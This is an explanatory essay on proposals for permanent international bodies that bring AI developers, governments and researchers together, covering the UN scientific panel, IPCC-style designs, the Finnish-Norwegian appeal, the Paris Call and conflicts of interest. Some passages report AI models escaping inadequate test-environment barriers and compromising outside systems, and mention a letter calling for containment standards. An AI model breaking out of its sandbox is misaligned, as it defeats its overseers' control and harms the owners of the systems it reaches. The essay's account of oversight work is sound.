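# An international scientific panel on generative AI: the case for permanent joint bodies of developers, governments and researchers

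## Why put developers, governments and researchers in one permanent body

A standing joint body on artificial intelligence is a permanent organisation in which AI companies, governments and independent researchers all have a defined role. It is meant to examine new AI models early, ideally before their public release, and assess their likely effects on the world. As of late 2026, few organisations include all three groups, and none of those combines early testing with worldwide membership and a say in decisions.

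Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Engineers build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and train it on enormous amounts of data instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. Those strengths are the model's *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them has, for practical purposes, the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for models that can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing a program and answering a chemistry question.

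Because a model is built this way, its makers have no complete list of what it can do, which makes it hard to judge in advance. They have to find out by trying. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A *developer* is a company that trains models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Few companies can afford to develop a frontier model from scratch, since it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers increasingly offer their models as *agents*, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

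### What each party knows and lacks

A developer knows more about its own model than anyone else does, and knows it earlier. It knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up in the process and how the model scored on internal evaluations. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies never disclose much of this. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as trade secrets and security, but companies can also stay silent to hide the use of unlicensed data. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and they can observe how people use a model after its release.

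Developers lack a disinterested position. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and many of the possible harms would fall on people who are customers of neither. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the *UN Panel*) in August 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) found that 91% of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector. It also found that companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

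Governments can make law, demand documents and stop a product. They also hold threat intelligence, meaning secret knowledge of who is trying to attack a power grid or make a weapon, and how far they have got. Without it, outsiders can only guess whether a model's help would make a difference to such people. Governments can also use their authority to block cooperation. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving early access to their models to the UK AI Security Institute (the *UK institute*), a government body that tests frontier models.

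Most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand what is changing, according to the UN Panel. The United States is a surprising example, because so many of the leading developers are based there. Its model-testing centre (the *US centre*, founded as the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI and, since autumn 2026, CAISSI) gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). A director arrived in April and left within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Governments are also not neutral, because many treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic rivalry, and a country that fears falling behind has its own reasons to hurry.

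Independent researchers in universities and non-profit institutes know how to design a fair test and have no model to sell, but they have limited access to frontier models. They can't afford to rebuild one to check a developer's claim, because the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Often they can only send requests to a finished model through an interface that the developer controls. This lets them catch a model giving dangerous answers, but methods that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity require much deeper access.

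In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, experts at the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* proposed that regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors preview models before deployment. They also warned that access only through an interface restricts independent evaluation.

High-level meetings since then have tended to leave one party out. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) described a G7 summit in June 2026 at which heads of state met with technology chief executives while the rest of the world looked on. Finlay contrasted it with the UN Panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so no company or government holds a seat.

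### The argument and where the objections strike

Supporters of a standing joint body put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. The knowledge needed to judge a new frontier model is split between developers, governments and researchers, and none of them can judge it well alone.
2. A model's consequences are harder to reverse after wide release than before.
3. Temporary committees start late, and lose their memory when they close.
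4. Therefore the world needs a permanent body in which all three parties take part and which examines models before release.

Premise 1 is the reason for making the body joint, premise 2 for giving it early access, and premise 3 for making it permanent. Someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 but doubts premise 1 should therefore want a well-funded government laboratory. If they doubt only premise 3, they could settle for a temporary commission before each big release.

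Some governments and developers have formally endorsed premise 1. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

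The split in knowledge between developers, governments and researchers doesn't by itself require a shared organisation, since a law could oblige developers to hand over their test results. But a disclosure law mostly produces answers to questions its drafters thought of. Developers discover what their models can do by trial, so the useful question may only come up during testing, when it helps to be able to consult the people who built the model. This seems a good argument for joint testing, but a weaker one for letting companies help write the conclusions.

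The strength of premise 2 depends on how the developer releases the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall such a model, and anyone who has it can strip out the safeguards and run it unmonitored. A developer that keeps the weights can still change or withdraw the model, but when hospitals, banks and schools have all built services on the same few models, fixing one of them disrupts all of those services. The risk may also start before release, because an agent that can break into outside systems is dangerous while it is still inside the company. The incidents behind the scientists' appeal that CNA reported included models that got past inadequate barriers around their test environments and compromised outside systems.

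The UN's own record supports the first half of premise 3. Lennon recounts in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* that Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of experts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and that they came up with the idea of a permanent panel. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, then received the list of nominees in February 2026 and a preliminary report that July. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. During 16 months of that period, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45%. The slow part was setting up the permanent body, though defenders of permanence can answer that this delay comes only once.

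There is less evidence about institutional memory. The UN Panel calls the existing meeting places for developers, states and scientists, from AI summits to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and wants something more sustained. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told member states in a briefing that they had created a body with a mandate, where previously there might have been a summit or a communiqué. But the departures at the US centre suggest that a formally permanent office can still lose the staff who remember its earlier work.

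The main objections attack different steps:

- **Capture**, the bending of a body's judgement towards the interests of those it assesses, is an objection to what supporters build on premise 1, because developers who bring their knowledge into the room bring their interests too.
- **Slowness** attacks the use of premise 2, because the time between training and release may be too short for an international body to do anything with it.
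- **Duplication** attacks premise 3, because permanent bodies now exist and another would compete with them for the same few experts.
- **Loss of secrecy** attacks the early access in the conclusion, because every outsider who handles an unreleased model is one more route by which its weights, or a recipe for misusing it, could leak.

Reducing duplication can make the work slower. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended a separate, scientist-led assessment of advanced AI, with its own permanent home, alongside a broader UN process, arguing that one organisation running both would risk losing speed and focus. On that view, working quickly requires some overlap. Keeping developers out of a joint body to prevent capture would not stop them from organising. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google,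 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

An earlier version of premise 2 is the Collingridge dilemma, described in *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and arranged their lives and businesses around it. That same process makes the technology hard to change.

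Collingridge advised putting less effort into predicting a technology's consequences and more into staying able to correct mistakes, through decisions that are reversible and flexible. Genus and Stirling list some ways to do this: keeping several technical options open, making a system tolerant of error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Frontier AI, in which many other systems depend on a handful of enormous models, looks close to the arrangement Collingridge warned against. A joint body following this advice would ask whether a developer can withdraw a model and whether its users have an alternative, as well as what the model might do.

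The UN Panel calls its version of the problem the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers need evidence for consequential choices, but evidence lags behind AI development, and by the time it exists it may be too late to choose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also warn that rules made too early may be useless or harmful, and may then stay in place. The two accounts aren't independent, because the UN Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* on this point, and Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel.

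Whether a joint body could ease the dilemma depends on why the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues trace the problem partly to information asymmetry, where a developer knows something outsiders don't, and partly to gaps in the science, where nobody knows. Early access can fairly directly fix the first problem, but it helps much less with the second, because even with full access researchers can't yet reliably explain why a model gave a particular answer. In the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) ask how policy can help produce evidence faster, which is probably the better question for a standing body.

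Collingridge's dilemma also seems to fit AI less well than it fits some other technologies. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time looks especially weak for AI because frontier models arrive in a series, so while one is still in the laboratory, millions of people are already using its predecessor. A permanent body could examine the earlier model, record what it expected, compare that with what happened, and use the results to assess the next model, which a committee that closed in between could not do.

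### Testing, assessing and advising

People who call for an international panel on AI may have different kinds of work in mind. One kind is *pre-release testing*, in which people outside the developer examine a model before it is generally available. They may run evaluations, attack the model's safeguards, or conduct an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Testers need access to the model, computing power and, in some cases, security clearances. They also have to work quickly because the developer has a launch date.

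Another job is to assess evidence. A *science-policy body*, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), does this for governments. It produces *assessment reports*, which review existing evidence and set out what experts agree on, what they dispute and what they don't know. The UN Panel works this way, and so does the *International AI Safety Report*, whose February 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025. Neither needs access to unreleased models, but their assessments therefore leave out the newest ones.

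The remaining job is to advise on decisions, such as whether a developer should delay a release or what a government should require of that developer. Both of those assessment efforts deliberately avoid giving such advice. The UN Panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* likewise treats independence from regulation as part of what makes such bodies credible. The brief also urges them to draw on private-sector insight without compromising their integrity, and to report faster than traditional panels do.

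One organisation could in principle do all of this, but testers have to keep developers' secrets, while people who write assessments have to show readers the evidence for their conclusions. An expert who did both jobs would sometimes know that a published finding was out of date but be unable to cite the evidence.

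## Proposals for joint bodies and how their designs differ

Most proposals for an international AI body favour either keeping developers' secrets or publishing evidence, because the two aims conflict. Proposals for an agreed public account of AI's risks tend to leave model testing to others, while proposals for tests or inspections tend to include little about public reporting. The designs also differ in who sits on the body, whether governments must approve what it publishes, whether it is permanent and what it produces.

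### Panels that assess evidence

Proposals in 2023 usually started from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summaries of scientists' reports line by line. France and Canada had proposed a similar body for AI in 2018, which led to the Global Partnership on AI. The 2023 proposals borrowed quite different features from the IPCC.

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for a panel that would assess the science as the IPCC does, but with as little politics as possible. Its signatories included Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The panel would recruit experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society around the world, and would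 cover only safety and security. It would regularly assess what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, what risks follow and when they might reach particular technical milestones.

A network of safety institutes would do the direct research, so the panel would not test models itself. It would help develop benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) where none existed. It would have no power to regulate, and the proposal gives governments no right to approve its findings. The call for a stable funding base implies a permanent organisation, but the proposal leaves the panel's funding sources and how it would govern itself for later discussion.

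The panel's dealings with developers would rest on trust. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information, but it would have no power to require anything of them. This limit invites scepticism because AI executives helped design the panel. A body with regulatory powers would probably hear less from the companies it regulated. But the panel would keep its access only as long as companies found it convenient, and they are most likely to find it inconvenient when a test has gone badly.

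Mulgan and Siddarth were more suspicious of the industry. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, they wrote that the big companies call for regulation in public while trying to minimise any restriction on their own plans. They proposed a Global AI Observatory, in which scientists would do most of the work and governments would decide what to do about it. Its remit would be much wider than safety and would include:

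- a worldwide database of incidents, with reports in a standard format;
- a registry of the AI systems that affect the most people, ideally with rules on giving outsiders access to models;
- shared figures on AI spending, uses and locations;
- working groups on the effects of AI on jobs, education, media and healthcare;
- policy options and model laws for governments to adapt;
- an annual report, with predictions about technologies likely to reach the market within a few years.

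The observatory would not run a testing laboratory, though its registry could give testers access. Mulgan and Siddarth thought the observatory would have to work far faster than the IPCC, and suggested gathering contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens. They also wanted to pay whistleblowers, as the United States does. This is the most ambitious of the assessment proposals and the most likely to run short of qualified staff, because a team that can maintain an incident database may not know how to forecast the labour market or draft a model law.

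*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, covers government approval most carefully. One of the four possible institutions it describes is a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks. Its main decision-making bodies would include states from every region, while scientists would dominate its working groups. If legitimacy mattered most, the commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line government approval.

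Ho and colleagues doubted that an AI body modelled on the IPCC would work as well as the IPCC itself. The IPCC assessment they cite drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states. When a government objects to a finding about sea level, the scientists can point to a mature discipline. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, so a government could more easily claim that the science was unsettled, and it would often be right. Ho and colleagues concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to produce a useful consensus, and that smaller, less formal panels of scientists could suit the pace of the technology better.

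The 2025 position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes a process without governments, led by one of the largest research conferences in machine learning. It argues that several institutions now produce evidence about AI and some summarise it, but none is responsible for finding out what researchers agree on. NeurIPS would start with pilot projects and borrow lessons from the IPCC. It would not test models or seek government approval for its statements. Using an existing conference that already has the researchers saves years of negotiation. However, many of those researchers work for developers, and ministers would have no reason to feel bound by a conference's statement.

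### Bodies that test models or set rules

In October 2023, Bockting and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that scientists should oversee generative AI. Their article, *Living guidelines for generative AI*, gave the clearest early plan for a body that tests models itself. A committee of independent scientists would write "living" guidelines for using the technology, revising them as it changed, and a scientific auditor would test and certify AI systems.

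The auditor would need enough computing power to run full-scale models and enough information about the code to judge how developers had trained them. It would measure each system against benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and bias, and would keep those benchmarks confidential as far as possible. Otherwise a developer could adjust a model to pass the test without improving its behaviour, as carmakers have done with emissions tests. The plan would address part of the secrecy problem by publishing a verdict on each system while withholding the benchmarks. The committee's guidelines would also be public.

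Ho and colleagues would instead give technical work with models to an AI Safety Project, something like the CERN physics laboratory. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models, mainly for research on reducing the risks. Ho and colleagues warn that developers might not grant enough access, and that recruiting good safety researchers could take them away from the companies where they are most useful.

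An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly check whether they had done so. Its members could be states alone or states together with companies and others. Checks could range from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to finding and inspecting large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. According to the paper, agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

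An organisation like this could enforce its standards without many inspectors if states restricted trade with countries it had not certified. In aviation, states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could similarly restrict imports of AI from countries that a governance organisation had not certified. That would give a developer's home government a commercial reason to join, but only if the countries imposing the restriction were willing to do without the product.

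The paper's remaining institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and supplies it to countries the market serves badly. The vaccine alliance Gavi is the precedent. Experts could use the Collaborative's systems to study threats before they arrived from elsewhere, though examining new models is not its purpose. Supplying AI has a drawback that supplying vaccines doesn't, since a system that can protect a poor country's power grid may also be able to attack another country's.

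### The institution that Finland and Norway want

In September 2026 the idea moved from think tanks to heads of government. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. The official text carries 22 names from 20 countries, though many reports called it a declaration by 22 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories.

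The appeal calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". It calls on governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

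So the institution would be a meeting place for states and a source of rules. The text does not give developers or researchers a seat, describe how the institution would run, or say whether it would publish reports. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The thresholds may be the hard part, because someone has to measure a model's capabilities to know whether it has crossed one, and do so early enough for a meeting to be useful. Such an institution would therefore depend on pre-release testing, whether or not it did any itself.

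Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The sponsors have been flexible about where to put it. Stubb would prefer an IAEA-like body inside the UN but did not want anyone to reject the plan merely because the UN would run it, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which cites Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the proposal, because those groups are more focused than the UN.

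The United States, China, Britain and France, the countries that matter most for such an institution, were not among the first signatories. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in the same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). More leaders joined later, bringing the total to more than 30 by the end of October (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

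That article summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who think such countries can act without waiting for the United States or China. India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and others could make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and on independent audits. They could also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. This applies the aviation method to market access instead of airspace. It looks more realistic than a worldwide treaty, but a developer might respond by releasing its newest model at home first and elsewhere later.

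Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies could carry on as before. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European AI law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. This is a strong argument about priorities but a weaker one against having an institution at all, since prosecuting a company for a past hack does not reveal what its next model can do.

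### Proposals since October 2026

The autumn's proposals have mostly been narrower. On 13 October a group of scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter about models capable of hacking. It had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories asked organisations to keep such models physically cut off from outside networks by default. They also asked for an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting the models and to record every case in which one got out of its test environment. Companies would have to report these cases, and the reports would eventually become public.

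The letter proposes consulting governments and a range of AI and security experts in setting up the body, but does not specify who would run it. The body would not test models or publish a general assessment of AI. This limited remit has the advantage that people who doubt AI is an existential threat can support it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential threat, according to CNA. Someone who holds that view can still want an engineering standard and a register of failures, but a body that first had to settle the question of human extinction would lose their support.

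The closest thing to an agreement among developers, governments and researchers is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by the six governments and ten companies mentioned earlier. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including the French institute Ifri and Bengio's research organisation LawZero, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

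ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, using an existing international network of government testing bodies. They would give special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to help qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways to shut them down. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers.

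A public repository could reduce secrecy, because testers would decide result by result what outsiders may see instead of withholding a whole report. It would also let readers compare two companies' models on the same scale. But the Paris Call does not create an organisation to do this. Its signatories agreed only to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that there was nothing wrong with the text, but that it provided no regulators and nobody to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

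The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed three days after Paris, commits the two governments to explore closer cooperation on testing between the UK institute and its Norwegian counterpart, and to talk more about international governance. It creates no institution and no legal obligations. Norway had called for a body like the IAEA seven weeks earlier, but here it also settled for something it could get immediately.

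Financial regulation is another model. Before the September appeal, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, Karadeglija reported. In December *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager 2026), a Greek translation of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, proposed a dedicated standard-setting body modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Robert Trager, who researches AI governance at Oxford and co-wrote the 2023 paper on four institutions, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI while China and the United States each believe they must outrun the other. Financial standard-setters work without a binding treaty. The Basel Committee, for example, writes rules for banks that have no legal force until national regulators adopt them.

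There is some evidence that countries adopt standards of this sort voluntarily. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the Financial Action Task Force's anti-money-laundering rules without being full members, because they consider it in their own interest. It is hard to say whether states would do the same for AI, because foreign banks may stop dealing with a bank that ignores international rules, and AI developers do not yet face a comparable consequence.

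### One body for everything, or two

These designs differ mainly in scope. Some people want one institution to cover AI's benefits, its social effects and its technical dangers. Others want a broad assessment and a separate one limited to the risks of the most advanced models.

One reason Mulgan and Siddarth give for a single body is that the UN has already created many digital committees with grand titles and little effect. They see the greatest danger as a number of unconnected efforts, none of which makes progress.

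A better reason for combining the subjects is that it encourages more governments to take part. A government whose main worries are jobs, local languages and access to the technology gains little from a panel on bioweapons and runaway agents, and may not send capable people to it. If the panel also covers that government's concerns, the government has a reason to join the discussions of the dangers. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal proposes this kind of bargain, asking for control of frontier models "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Ho and colleagues likewise suggest that access to a collaborative's technology could reward countries for accepting stricter rules.

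They also identify a drawback of starting with a small group of like-minded states. Such a group can make decisions more easily, but may find it harder to enlist other countries later, because those countries had no part in writing the rules. This is a serious problem for a technology in which China is one of the two leading powers.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued for separate bodies in the Carnegie Endowment's two-track plan of 2024, because the work needs to be fast and the science is still limited. Governments would take part in the UN's broad assessment but not in the scientists' report on advanced AI, and neither track would test models. A dispute between governments over trade or development could then hold up the broad report without delaying the technical one. Ho and colleagues take a similar view of standards, arguing that broad membership helps where lasting consensus matters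 but that smaller groups may have to deal with urgent risks first.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) treat designing a scientific panel as balancing rigour against legitimacy, and the dispute over scope is largely about where each is needed. A finding that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen is useful to the model's developer and to a testing institute even if no government has endorsed it, so a small, fast body is enough to produce it. If the aim is to persuade a state to restrain its own AI industry, involving that state in the assessment may matter more than avoiding a few months' delay.

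For technical risk, the argument for two bodies looks stronger on balance, since an assessment that arrives after the next generation of models has little value, however many countries endorse it. The drawback is that somebody has to carry findings from one body to the other. In practice, two tracks have already emerged, with the UN Panel covering AI broadly and the *International AI Safety Report* concentrating on risk. Secretary-General António Guterres has also invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute to the UN Panel's work from outside, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. This gives the panel input from the people closest to the models without making them members.

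### The designs compared

"Implied" in the table means that the proposal describes continuing work without discussing how long the body should last.

| Proposed body | Who sits on it | Does it test models? | Do governments approve its output? | Is it permanent? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI Safety | Experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society | No, but it develops benchmarks | No such role proposed | Implied | Regular assessments of capabilities, risks and timelines |
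| Global AI Observatory | Mainly scientists | No | Not specified | Implied | Annual report, incident database, registry of systems |
| Commission on Frontier AI | States, with scientists leading the working groups | No | Possibly, line by line | Implied | Consensus reports |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | States, possibly with companies and others | Possibly, as part of monitoring | Not specified | Implied | Standards and help in applying them |
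| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Not its main purpose | Not specified | Implied | Access to advanced AI |
| AI Safety Project | Researchers and engineers | Yes, if developers give access | Not specified | Not specified | Safety research |
| *Nature* guidelines committee and auditor | Independent scientists | Yes | No such role proposed | Implied | Living guidelines and certificates |
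| Two-track plan | Scientists on the risk track, governments as well on the UN track | No | Not on the risk track | Yes | Separate broad and technical reports |
| NeurIPS consensus process | Conference researchers, including developers' staff | No | No | The conference is, the process would start as a pilot | Statements of what researchers agree on |
| Finnish-Norwegian institution | States; no seats specified for others | It would "enable verification" | Not specified | Implied | Standards and meetings at capability thresholds |
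| Scientists' containment body | Not specified | No | Not specified | Implied | Containment standards and a register of failures |
| Paris Call mechanism | Not settled; governments, companies and non-profits signed the call | Through existing testing bodies | Not specified | Still under study | Common evaluation framework and public repository |

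## Who sits on the body and how conflicts of interest are handled

The people who understand a new AI model best usually work for the company that built it. A joint body has to decide whether these people should help write its conclusions, only answer its questions, or stay outside altogether. The UN Panel picks individual experts, a few of whom happen to work for technology companies. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the *ozone panel*) of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, deliberately recruits people from industry.

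### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The General Assembly adopted the UN Panel's rules by consensus on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The resolution's Spanish text, *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento del Panel Científico Internacional* (UN General Assembly, 2025), limits the panel to non-military AI and gives its 40 members three-year terms in a personal capacity. The membership must balance regions and genders and cover several disciplines. UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation rule would stop one company from filling the panel with its own people, but so far only universities have reached the limit. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists two people each from Princeton and ETH Zurich, and no more than one from any company.

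Countries disagreed about how much say governments should have. Oweke, who took part in the talks on behalf of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which pay for much of the world's AI research.

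Under the compromise, governments could nominate candidates and would vote on the final list, but UN officials chose who was on it. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies then reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the science and culture agency UNESCO, and the UN's digital office. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to give due consideration to governments' nominees but did not have to pick them. In February 2026 he sent the Assembly 40 names for the 40 seats, so member states could not choose among candidates.

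UN members approved the list of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to Desmarais in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This objection to the UN's role would have applied to any choice of experts.

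Two Americans joined anyway: Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguistics expert from the University of Colorado. They could join because members serve in a personal capacity, which also means that their presence does not commit the US government to anything. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Unless the Assembly reappoints some members, the next panel will have nobody who served on this one.

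### Company jobs and the rules on conflicts

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. Based on the membership list, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Counting start-ups and companies outside the US roughly doubles the number. These members include Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Román Orús, who co-founded the software company Multiverse Computing. The list includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

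Panel members with university posts can also have conflicts of interest. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, is also co-president of the research organisation LawZero and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, on which the panel drew heavily. These professional interests are ordinary and probably unavoidable in a field with so few senior people, but a reader who wants to know why the panel stresses some risks more than others might reasonably ask about them.

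The resolution covers such interests in principle. Every candidate had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members have to keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these declarations, and it doesn't specify who reviews them or what happens when someone finds a conflict. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and adopted a vague text instead. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write the conflict-of-interest rules and apply them, whereas at the IPCC a meeting of all member governments sets the policy.

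At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June 2026, the EU's delegate asked the co-chairs how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to major technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that companies and governments were bound to take an interest in the panel's work, but that it had guarded against interference from the start, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent* (2026). The safeguards included continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. Members who worried about undue influence raised it with one another.

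These measures could stop a company from getting hold of a draft. They would do less about an employee who sincerely shares the company's outlook, which is probably the more common problem. They also depend on openness within the panel, so outsiders have to trust that they work.

An event in New York on 21 September showed how awkward this can be. A reporter asked about recent warnings from people who had left AI companies, in particular Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they do and don't know. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* adds that an engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had made similar warnings. Barral, an executive of a leading developer,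 was therefore speaking as a member of the UN Panel about warnings over the industry, including those of a former colleague.

Nothing suggests that Barral was speaking for Google. Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for a technology company, also argued for a calmer discussion at the same event. But when an expert's scientific judgement suits their employer, an audience can't tell how much the employer influenced it.

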